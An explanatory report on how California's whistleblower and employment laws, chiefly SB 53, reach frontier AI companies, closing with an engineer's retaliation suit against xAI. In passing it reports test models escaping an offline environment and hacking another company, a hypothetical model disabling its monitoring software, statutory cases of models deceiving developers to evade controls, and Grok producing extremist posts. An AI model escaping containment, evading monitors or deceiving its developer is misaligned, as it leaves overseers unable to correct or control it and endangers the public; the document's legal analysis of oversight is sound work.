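# California's Employee Protections as Leverage over AI Developers

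## How a state can reach an AI company through its employees

California regulates the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence through laws on what they develop and sell and laws on how they treat their workers. The chief example of the first kind is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. SB 53 also added whistleblower rules for certain staff at AI companies. Other California laws forbid employers in every industry to punish staff who report suspected violations of law, and make most contracts that bar a worker from joining a competitor unenforceable.

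The companies are mainly OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. Legislators did not write most employment law to govern these companies, but it can now serve that purpose because a fairly small number of people know how the most capable models behave before anyone outside the companies does, and many of those people work in California. How much the state can do with this depends on what gives a state the power to influence an AI company.

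### Four connecting factors

Lawyers use the term "connecting factor" for a fact that ties a company to a state. The text of a statute does not always supply one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis written just before the bill passed, describes whom the law covers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had, with its affiliates, over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Neither definition mentions a place. American courts ordinarily presume that a state's statute governs conduct inside the state, so something else has to tie the company to California. That could be its headquarters, its sales, its computers or the place where its employees work, and a company can escape some of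 these ties far more easily than others.

A company's headquarters matters most in court, because courts in its home state can hear almost any claim against it, including claims about events elsewhere. But a headquarters is easy to change on paper. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in order to sell shares to the public, lists Delaware as its state of incorporation and an address on Market Street in San Francisco as its principal office. That address is a mail drop popular with local startups, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, a column from the financial weekly Barron's. A company could replace such an address by filing a few forms. Moving the executives and the teams around them is harder, but the difficulty is in moving people, and the headquarters adds little to it. A state may also hesitate to press a company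 that it wants to keep. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* cites an August 2026 report that California had drawn $366 billion of AI-related venture capital that year, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. It also cites budget projections in which the money helped turn a state deficit into a surplus.

A state can regulate any company that sells to customers there, wherever the company is based. New York and Illinois have followed California with similar laws, which affect a company in San Francisco because it sells in those states. To avoid a state's law, the company would have to give up its customers there or offer them a different product. Nobody outside the companies can say exactly what that would cost, but hiring gives a rough idea of where the customers are. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (2026),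 by Denain and Hutcheson for the research group Epoch AI, counted open positions at the leading laboratories in early March 2026. It found that 52% of Anthropic's open sales roles and 55% of OpenAI's were in the United States, with the rest in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Leaving the American market would be ruinous for either company, and leaving California's would at least hurt. Sales law has a different weakness, in that it has little effect while a company uses a model only for testing or internal research, because nobody has bought anything yet.

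The location of its computers is an AI company's weakest tie to California. Anthropic rents much of its computing from others. Mint reports that Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, total $900.9 billion, with Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and SpaceX among the suppliers. Augment Pulse, an investor newsletter and so a source to treat with some caution, cites SpaceX's share filing for the figure of $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays for a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 specialised chips. A company that disliked one state's rules on data centres could move its next training run to another state, because the work can be sent over a network, though long contracts would make the move expensive for a while.

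A company can move its employees out of California only if they agree to go. Labor law generally follows the place where a person does the work, so a company that wants its researchers out of reach of California's Labor Code must persuade them to leave or replace them. Those who refuse can find another employer nearby. Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile tied themselves more closely to San Francisco. SFist (2026) reports that Anthropic took a 13-year lease on a 27-storey tower downtown. *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount in 2026* (The Straits Times), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI's offices in the city exceed one million square feet. Leases are only moderate evidence that the companies will stay, since a tenant can sublet.

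### Employment law and what insiders know

Most American employees work "at will", meaning either side may end the job at any time, without notice or a reason. Retaliation law is an exception. It bars employers from dismissing, demoting or otherwise punishing someone for making a report that the law protects. California's general retaliation provision is Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, which also forbids employers to adopt rules that stop staff from giving information about suspected violations to certain recipients. An employee who loses a job after making a report can go to court, where the dispute is usually about why the employer acted.

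Whether the law protects a whistleblower's report depends on its content, who made it and who received it. Employees can report to a manager or compliance office inside the firm, or to a regulator, the police or the press outside it. Outside reports carry more risk, and a law that protects a report to the attorney general may not protect the same disclosure to a newspaper. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request and the legislature drew on for SB 53, notes that most existing protections cover all of an organisation's employees, and that a central question in AI is whether they should also cover contractors. It adds that American law generally protects public employees better than private ones, though private companies build most AI models.

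Regulators want reports from employees because they cannot see inside AI companies themselves. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that intellectual property protections often hide crucial information about AI systems, and that whistleblowers have proved especially useful where a company knows much more than its overseers. This gap in knowledge is wider for unreleased models. SB 53 requires a public transparency report when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. For models used internally, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The developer writes this summary, which is confidential and exempt from public-records requests, and an employee who ran the tests knows what it left out.

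In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of an offline environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times, his office said that the full extent of such incidents remained unknown because the company had not answered its detailed questions, and it invited anyone with relevant information to come forward. Although the state has subpoena power, it was in effect asking insiders for help. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, describes the state's dependence on information from inside companies as part of the law's design. According to the study, the law relies on companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and leaves public bodies to check the claims.

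Insiders have strong reasons to keep quiet, however. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that staff may fear breaking confidentiality agreements, and that a model's release or a rise in the company's value can act as a shared reward. At Anthropic, the financial incentive is large. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports, citing the share filing, that outstanding stock options had a paper value of $98.2 billion in June 2026, of which holders could already exercise $50.1 billion. The remaining $48 billion or so was still subject to conditions, and employees who leave or are dismissed commonly forfeit such awards. Back pay awarded two years after a dismissal may seem small compared with that loss.

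The best systematic evidence on what leads people to blow the whistle comes from other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers cases from 1978 to 2020 across 15 industries and concludes that whistleblower programmes work better with financial rewards, legal protection, anonymous channels, adequate staff and funding, and advice for people who are still deciding. The cases provide little evidence of how many others knew something and stayed silent, because they all involve people who did blow the whistle.

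### Three ways employees exert leverage

Whistleblower law exists to protect employees who carry information out of a company. How useful that information is to a state depends on what the recipient can do with it. A report to the attorney general may prompt an investigation or help direct one already under way. Information that reaches the public can lead customers, investors and legislators to put pressure on the company. In 2024 several current and former employees of frontier AI companies, along with outside researchers, signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The California report took up the subject the next year.

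Employees can also leave, which deprives the company of skills that are hard to replace, and they sometimes explain their reasons publicly. Jacob Coxon, who had done research on pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model) at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). Most people who leave make no such statement. Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British data company, on people who left DeepMind over the previous twelve months: 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Current and former staff gave reasons including cash offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in companies about to go public. Some researchers also objected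 to DeepMind's shift from open-ended science to commercial products.

Researchers put pressure on an employer by quitting, even without giving a reason, if they are free to take another job. Google DeepMind reportedly holds some researchers to non-compete agreements of six to twelve months on full pay (Fortune, 2025). California law would void such a term for most workers.

Staff can also refuse or protest together, and a few hundred engineers can stop a project that one engineer could not. Federal labor law protects joint action by most private-sector employees over their working conditions, though it is uncertain how far that covers a protest about the safety of a model. The strength of a collective refusal depends on how much the company needs those particular people, which may be changing. Mint reports Anthropic's claim that its Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to its code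 in September 2026. If that figure is a fair guide to the work as a whole, which is doubtful, fewer people are in a position to notice something wrong, and a walkout would hurt the company less than it would have two years earlier.

### Where the staff work

All of this depends on how many of the relevant people are in California, and the public figures are poor. Anthropic's are the most useful. Its president, Daniela Amodei, told the San Francisco Chronicle in January 2026 that the company had over 1,300 employees in the Bay Area, according to a statement reproduced by SFist. IBTimes UK reports that the company's share filing lists about 940 employees in total at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. These figures are a poor basis for estimating the share of staff in the Bay Area, because the company grew so quickly between January and September 2026.

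OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to two unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. The annual accounts of its British subsidiary are a much better source. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) uses them to report an average of 110 employees in 2025, at a total cost of £258 million, mostly salaries and share awards. The London office was small and very expensive, which suggests that OpenAI was paying for scarce people where it found them.

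Comparable counts by city are lacking for Google DeepMind, Meta's AI staff and xAI. The closest substitute is Zeki's analysis, which uses public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. It excludes managers, interns and customer-facing staff, so it is closer to the group that matters here than any total headcount. But Zeki is a vendor, its method may miss people with little public information, and the figures in Nolan's article break down staff no more finely than by region. Those figures show DeepMind's share of such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa falling from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26, while Anthropic and Mistral, a French company, gained.

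Total headcount is also a poor proxy for the number of researchers. Denain and Hutcheson found that research made up only 12% of Anthropic's open roles and 7% of OpenAI's, against 31% and 28% for sales and related work. Postings show whom a company wants to hire, and its current staff may be divided differently. Still, if nearly half of new sales staff are to work abroad, a company's workforce could spread around the world while its research teams stayed where they are. Research could also expand abroad. DeepMind opened a research laboratory in Singapore in late 2025, and The Next Web's *US AI giants are colonising London, and squeezing its startups* describes Anthropic taking a new base in the same London district as OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta. It seems safe to say that San Francisco is the main site for OpenAI and Anthropic, but the share of their researchers covered by California's labor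 law is unknown.

### Durable or merely informative

One view is that employment law can work where sales law fails, because researchers are the hardest of a company's assets to move. A company can keep a model off the market or rent computers in Tennessee and still need the same few hundred people, who have homes in the Bay Area and rival employers nearby. On this view, protecting those people gives a state leverage over the company before release, when sales law applies least. But a company can put its next team in London or Singapore without moving anyone, which reduces the share of its staff that California law covers.

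Sceptics accept that the state's hold on AI companies through their employees may last, but doubt that it is worth much. Employment law protects employees who disclose information, but it does not empower the recipients to halt a training run or block a release. The state needs some other law for that, and the ones it has may be mild. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly committee. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, by Mint's account, so the maximum penalty equals about twelve minutes of its revenue. Defenders of employment law can answer that disclosures feed lawsuits, press coverage and investors' judgement, any of which may cost a company far more than the fine. Sceptics reply that the power then belongs to the courts, the press and investors.

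Both views could be partly right, since one is about how long the state's influence lasts and the other about how strong it is, but they predict different things. If researchers are the immovable asset, companies should yield to staff and to California's labor rules even when they could relocate, and a company that built an equally good team abroad would be strong evidence against that view. If employment law yields only information, protected reports should lead to inquiries and headlines but have little effect on training and release schedules.

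## What SB 53 protects, and for whom

Most of SB 53 covers what developers must publish and report, and is part of California's Business and Professions Code. The whistleblower rules are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code and take up less than three of the sixteen pages of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). They forbid frontier developers to silence or punish certain employees who report certain dangers to certain recipients. Nearly all the argument about these rules concerns how narrowly the legislature defined those employees, dangers and recipients.

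### Which companies it binds

The 10^26 computing operations that make a company a frontier developer include those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that rewards a model for good results), so a company can reach the threshold by continuing to train a model it already has. Only large frontier developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue, are required to run an anonymous reporting channel and are subject to SB 53's civil penalties.

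The statute creates no register of frontier developers, and developers seldom disclose how much computing power they used. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only two publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. That count was cautious even then. In a letter reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic had told legislators in September 2025 that the bill would govern systems built by "frontier AI developers like Anthropic". The San Francisco Public Press also counts Anthropic among the firms subject to the law.

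The $33 billion in revenue that Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026 is already 66 times the threshold for 2027, and Google and Meta earn far more. After most of another year of larger training runs, all three have probably also trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but an employee may have no way to check, since companies tend to treat the number of operations as a trade secret. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and it must consider whether outsiders can verify who meets them.

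### Covered employees and everyone else

The chapter's strongest protection belongs to covered employees, those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A critical safety incident is any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or alters or steals them, and this leads to death, injury or loss of property;
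- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or suffers injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

The number of employees covered depends on how "responsible" is read. The Institute for Law & AI points out that anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for preventing the theft of weights, so a broad reading could cover a substantial share of a laboratory's staff. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team members who deal with catastrophic risk. The Institute expects that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are covered, but a court may have to decide. The Labor Code's wording gives the broad reading some support. SB 53's reporting rules count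 stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. The Labor Code's whistleblower chapter also counts thefts that cause loss of property, so a security engineer can be a covered employee because of a theft that the company would have no duty to report.

Covered employees may report a danger that breaks no law. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities create a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful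 human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user.

The list of critical safety incidents determines who is a covered employee, but not what that employee may report. Covered employees may report a danger arising from a risk if they have reasonable cause to believe in it, so an evaluator doesn't have to wait for a death or turn out to be right. Some readers have been misled because three of the four incidents on the list involve harm that has already happened. The San Francisco Public Press, for example, concluded that employees have protection only after harm has occurred, or if they correctly predict a disaster.

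The definition of catastrophic risk is still demanding. The Institute observes that a danger of 49 deaths seems to fall outside it, as would hundreds of deaths that one model caused in separate incidents at different times. A cyberattack directed by a person is also outside it, however large. The legislature also excluded risks from information already publicly available in similar form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objects to the federal exception, citing atomic tests in Nevada that were lawful and injured many people. The exception could matter because the Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. A fall in a company's share price does not count toward the $1 billion either,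 because section 1107.2 excludes lost equity value from property damage.

All other employees must rely on Section 1102.5, which covers only suspected violations of law. SB 53 leaves that section in place and creates new violations they can report. A frontier developer breaks the law if it makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, deploys a new model without a transparency report, or fails to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. The deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

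Perhaps the most useful new violation is a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework describing how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk, and to comply with it. Before 2026, a company that released a model in breach of its own safety policy might have broken no law, and an employee who reported the breach might have had no protection. Now the breach is a violation, and any employee of a large developer may report it. However, a company can give its staff less to report by writing a vaguer framework.

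This leaves a gap for an ordinary employee who sees a catastrophic danger when nobody has broken a rule. Luskin thinks the gap is smaller than it looks, because California courts already allow wrongful dismissal claims when a firing violates public policy, and those claims don't depend on SB 53's thresholds. That may be right, but an employee deciding whether to speak up can't know whether a judge would later agree.

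### Where a report can go

A covered employee may report to the attorney general, to a federal authority, to anyone with authority over the employee, or to another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include newspapers or the public. Luskin asks whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. It must be California's, since the statute lists federal authorities separately and requires the same attorney general to report to the state legislature. The statute does not define "federal authority", and both Luskin and the Institute doubt that it includes members of Congress.

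The Office of Emergency Services is also missing from SB 53's list of protected recipients, although it receives the companies' own incident reports and their confidential summaries of risk from internal use. Section 1102.5 protects employees who report to the office directly, but only when they suspect a violation of law. The attorney general may pass a covered employee's report on to other state agencies, so the office could still see both accounts if someone thinks to forward the employee's report.

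Covered employees can also use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. According to the committee's summary of existing law, the identities of the caller and employer must be kept confidential during the initial review. The Institute's criticism that the outside channels have no confidentiality requirement is therefore a little too strong for the hotline. The employees' reports are also exempt from public-records requests.

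Under SB 53, a frontier developer must not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. Signing such a contract is therefore a breach even if the company never enforces it. Another clause forbids contracts that prevent a covered employee from making disclosures protected by Section 1102.5. Neither clause covers a promise not to criticise the company in public.

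The developer must tell covered employees about these rights. It can post a notice in every workplace and give equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or it can send each covered employee a written notice once a year and make sure each one acknowledges it. The second method requires the company to decide who is covered, even if it would prefer to keep the category vague. An employee who receives the notice has good evidence of being covered.

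Large developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The sharing requirement does not apply to an officer or director whom the report accuses. The quarterly rule may do more than its wording suggests, because directors at an AI company might otherwise hear about safety concerns only from the executives who had dismissed them.

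The Institute finds several weaknesses in the channel. The statute does not specify who should run it, so a company could give the job to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company. It also does not expressly forbid the company from working out who made a report, which may be easy if only a small team has access to the information reported. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports honestly on thin evidence and is then identified may therefore have no claim under the chapter.

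From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about covered employees' reports. This will be the first official evidence of whether anyone uses the chapter. The yearly report need not count employees who relied on Section 1102.5 alone, so a low figure could mean that staff are not reporting concerns, that few of them are covered, or that most have reported violations under the older law.

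The state's power to act on a report is less certain than an employee's right to make one. That power is weakest for the reports the chapter newly protects, those about dangers that break no law. In the Institute's view, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene where nobody has broken a law, the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

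### Three examples

Suppose an evaluator at a large frontier developer in San Francisco finds that an unreleased model repeatedly disables the software that monitors it. Her managers keep using the model inside the company, and the company's framework has no rule against this. She is a covered employee, and a model evading its developer's control is one of the three ways a catastrophic risk can arise under SB 53. The law protects her if she reports the danger to the attorney general, provided she has reasonable cause to believe it is specific, substantial and on the required scale. The scale is the difficult part, because an evaluation can show that a model escapes monitoring without showing how many people might be hurt. If she had instead found that the model was very good at helping human hackers, she would not be protected for reporting that danger unless the company had also broken a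 law.

An engineer who builds the same company's billing system reads in a new transparency report that outside testers examined the final version of a model, but he knows from a colleague that they saw only an earlier one. He is almost certainly not a covered employee under SB 53. However, a large developer must summarise how far third parties took part in its risk assessments, and it must not make materially false statements about following its framework. Section 1102.5 therefore protects him if he reports a suspected violation to a government agency or his manager, as long as he has reasonable cause to think the statement unlawful. He keeps that protection even if the company has a defence because the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If he believed every statement in the report but thought the model too dangerous to release, neither SB 53's employee protections nor Section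 1102.5 would help him.

The last case is a tester who works for an outside firm hired by the developer and makes the same discovery as the evaluator. The chapter does not protect her, because she is not the developer's employee, and the developer can end its contract with her firm. If her own firm dismissed her for reporting a suspected violation to a state agency, Section 1102.5 might give her a claim against the firm, but not against the developer. The Institute suggests that a contractor who works full time for one developer over a long period could argue in court that she is in substance an employee. That argument looks weak for someone on a short testing project. AI companies often use contractors for this work, so the only difference between the evaluator and the tester may be which company pays them.

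### How the chapter narrowed

Earlier versions would have protected the tester. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, carried a more ambitious bill in 2024, SB 1047, which would have required safety protocols before training and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to the San Francisco Public Press, its whistleblower section covered employees, contractors, advisers and board members who reported a risk of serious harm. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting mainly that it regulated models by size and cost regardless of how they were used. He then commissioned the expert report published in June 2025.

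The experts noted that many whistleblower laws protect only reports of violations, and that releasing a model against a company's own safety policy might not break any law. They wrote that policymakers "may consider" covering a broader range of activities. The Public Press overstates this as a recommendation to protect any employee or contractor who raises any safety risk. The experts only raised the question of whether to protect contractors.

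Wiener's bill at first offered broad protections. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July, contains the bill's text at that time, including amendments Wiener had accepted. The table compares that text with the law Newsom signed on 29 September.

| | July 2025 text | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Who could report | All employees and corporate officers, plus contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers and board members who worked on catastrophic risk | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
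| Lawful dangers they could report | Activities that "pose a catastrophic risk" | A "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| Form of the catastrophe | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Outside testing firms | Developers could not bar them by contract from reporting | No provision |
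| Highest civil penalty | $10 million, for repeated knowing violations that endangered life | $1 million |

The July amendments made the bill stricter for companies by lowering the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and the lower figure survived. But nearly all the later changes to the whistleblower provisions reduced protection. The Public Press traces the main cuts to amendments made between 2 and 5 September, when new wording replaced dozens of lines. The committee heard the amended bill on 11 September, and its staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

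It is unclear who asked for the cuts. Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall the details, and a spokesperson declined to name the organisations and people involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. His staff said that he had talks with TechNet, a trade group, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance" before it publicly supported the bill. This does not show that either organisation asked for the change to the whistleblower chapter.

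### The arguments over the cuts

The companies' objections are easier to document than their influence. In July, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce said that the whistleblower chapter needed more safeguards against abuse, which could harm a developer's trade secrets, intellectual property and reputation. It feared that even a rule limited to people who worked on critical risk could cover anyone who tested a model. In September, after the cuts, the coalition still objected that the bill rewrote whistleblower law for one industry. It argued that researchers often disagree about what is risky, and that protecting reports of illegal acts draws a clearer line than protecting reports of danger.

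Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended a narrower chapter on similar grounds. He told the Public Press that if too many people had these protections, a very high number might use them unfairly. Encode wanted to protect the public while taking seriously the laboratories' concern for their trade secrets. The governor's veto of the last bill was also a political reason to compromise. Wiener called SB 53 a "light touch" law, and Anthropic's letter listed "clear whistleblower protections" among the bill's merits.

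The trade-secret argument is weaker than it first appears. The July text and the signed law let employees report to the same kinds of recipients, and neither protects anyone who goes to the press. A report to the attorney general is exempt from public-records requests, and the attorney general must strongly consider trade secrets before passing it on. More people would still see the information, and one of them might leak it, but any company that answers an investigator's questions faces the same risk.

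The worry about mistaken reports is more persuasive. An evaluator can make a reasonable report that turns out to be wrong, and a developer that cannot discipline her for it may still have to spend time and legal fees answering it. But this is a better reason to require reasonable cause for a report, which the bill already did, than to exclude people by job title. An unqualified engineer with no real evidence would not meet that requirement.

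The coalition's July letter objected to calling contractors "employees" because the label might later cause confusion over their legal status. It proposed a new term, "covered person", that would include both employees and contractors. The September amendment went further than the coalition's published request and removed contractors altogether.

The Public Press compared SB 53 with laws for other industries. It found that federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect contractors as well as employees, and protect reports of safety hazards that break no law, and that California's health care law does much the same. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers and had backed an early draft, called the narrowing "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy complained that an employee would need a crystal ball to show how much damage a risk would cause.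 That overstates the legal test, but the test may feel that way to someone about to risk a job. The Institute also fears that the test will deter employees from reporting, and adds that the chapter does not protect family members, although in the Bay Area both spouses often work in the AI industry.

Wiener replied that SB 53 protects reports of unsafe practices that may not violate any law, which he called "a very bold new step". The law extends protection beyond Section 1102.5, but it is later and narrower than the laws on aircraft and hospitals.

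### What retaliation would cost a company

SB 53's $1 million penalty applies when a large developer fails to publish or report what it should, makes a false statement, or ignores its own framework, but not when it retaliates against an employee. According to the Institute's analysis, retaliation falls under the Labor Code's general penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. For the smallest company that could count as a large developer, with $500 million in annual revenue, $10,000 is 0.002% of that revenue and $1 million is 0.2%.

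The gap between the two penalties also weakens the deterrent against retaliation. Suppose a company has made a false statement that would cost it $1 million if the attorney general proved it, and one employee knows. Dismissing her adds at most $10,000 in fines. If fines were all that mattered, dismissing her would save the company money on average whenever it lowered the chance of exposure by more than one percentage point, since 1% of $1 million is $10,000.

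The employee can also sue, so the developer risks more than a fine. Employees at OpenAI's London office cost an average of £2.3 million each in 2025. If a researcher in San Francisco earned a similar amount, two years of lost pay would come to about £4.6 million, several hundred times the $10,000 fine. Much of that money is share awards, which a court might treat differently from salary, but even a small fraction of it would be many times the fine.

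The chapter also makes such a suit easier to win. The employee must first show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. If she wins, the court may order the company to pay her lawyers. While the case continues, she can ask the court for a temporary order against the retaliation, and she needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would frighten other staff into silence, and an order that is granted stays in force during an appeal. The company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

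A developer may worry more about an early court order than about damages, because the order could require it to keep paying, and perhaps keep employing, someone it has just tried to remove. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal messages and test results, which a developer preparing to sell shares might pay a good deal to avoid.

Luskin doubts the remedies are that strong. The chapter does not mention back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, so she expects litigation over what a winning employee can recover. It also leaves in force arbitration agreements, in which employees give up the right to a public trial. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Charles Grassley proposed in May 2025, would void such agreements and cover contractors and former employees. The Institute is more confident that an employee could recover damages, and SB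 53 does preserve every remedy available under other state laws. Until a court rules on a case, SB 53 probably deters retaliation against the best-paid staff with good lawyers, but much less against a junior employee who has signed an arbitration agreement.

### The November 2026 proposal

On 18 November 2026 Newsom released "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", a paper that the state's Government Operations Agency wrote in consultation with four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The news organisation CalMatters reports that the paper recommends extending the existing protections for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees. That would reverse the most contested cut of September 2025 and also protect former employees, whom a company can no longer dismiss but may still be able to sue.

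Two of the paper's other proposals would make protection for contractors more important. The state would license independent auditors to test AI models, and it would consider assigning auditors to companies so that companies no longer choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Like the contracted tester, auditors have no protection under SB 53 if a developer punishes them for a report. If the state relied on them more heavily without changing the Labor Code, much of its knowledge about AI models would come from people its whistleblower law doesn't protect.

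The paper also proposes cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Any employee may report a missed deadline as a violation, so the shorter limit would give employees grounds to go to the state almost two weeks earlier.

Whistleblowers do not seem to be the governor's priority. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists emergency shutdown powers, baseline standards, third-party oversight and a power to cap AI systems that design their own successors as its headline proposals. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority, but his statement as CalMatters quotes it does not mention whistleblowers. Wiener has won a seat in Congress, so another legislator would have to carry the change. Members can propose bills from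 7 December 2026, when they return to Sacramento, and the companies that objected to protecting contractors in 2025 can object again.

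## Devin Kim's suit against xAI and the general law on retaliation

Devin Kim, an engineer at xAI, lost his job on 15 September 2025, two weeks before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. On 9 June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in the Superior Court for Santa Clara County. He claims that xAI fired him for raising concerns about the safety of its chatbot, Grok. His main claim is under Section 1102.5, the state's general retaliation law. Much of what Kim reported was about what a model might do, so the case tests how far that law can protect someone whose job is to identify AI risks.

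### What Kim alleges

*Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, 2026) gives the only detailed account of the dispute. It presents Kim's side, and no court has tested its allegations.

Kim says that he joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, after asking to speak to its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, about how the company handled risk. He built software for collecting training data and analysing experiments. In December 2024 xAI promoted him, and he began reporting to Jimmy Ba, a co-founder. That month, after xAI released Grok's image generator, he complained to Ba and Hendrycks that safety work had too few resources. In January 2025 he warned that Grok could give usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. He raised the same risk in July and proposed strengthening the tests and training the model to refuse dangerous questions. Kim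 alleges that Ba dismissed such warnings, telling him and others that "AI safety is useless".

His other complaint was about bias. In June 2025 he and Hendrycks began studying whether Grok had political biases and treated racial groups differently. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in posts on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". The company apologised and blamed outdated code and manipulation by users, according to Financial Express. Kim alleges that the real cause was clumsy instructions meant to correct a supposed bias in the model. Kim moved to the safety team full time that month. In August he sent xAI's legal department a written report on discrimination in the model, and Ba received a copy. He also presented the findings to the head of legal and later to Musk.

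Kim says that he gave Musk another update on Friday 12 September, and that Musk told him Ba had been unable to name a single rubric the company used to evaluate its models. Kim had planned a demonstration for the company's leaders the following week, but on Monday evening Ba told him that the safety project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Kim called Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected that there was no basis for the dismissal. Kim alleges that Hendrycks spoke to Ba again that night and found that Ba kept changing his reason.

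xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to questions about the suit, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Press coverage carries no reply from Ba either. He left xAI in February 2026 for the University of Toronto. Kim became president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks co-founded, shortly before he sued. Hendrycks is therefore both the most important witness to the dismissal and a close colleague of the plaintiff, and xAI's lawyers can be expected to point this out to a jury.

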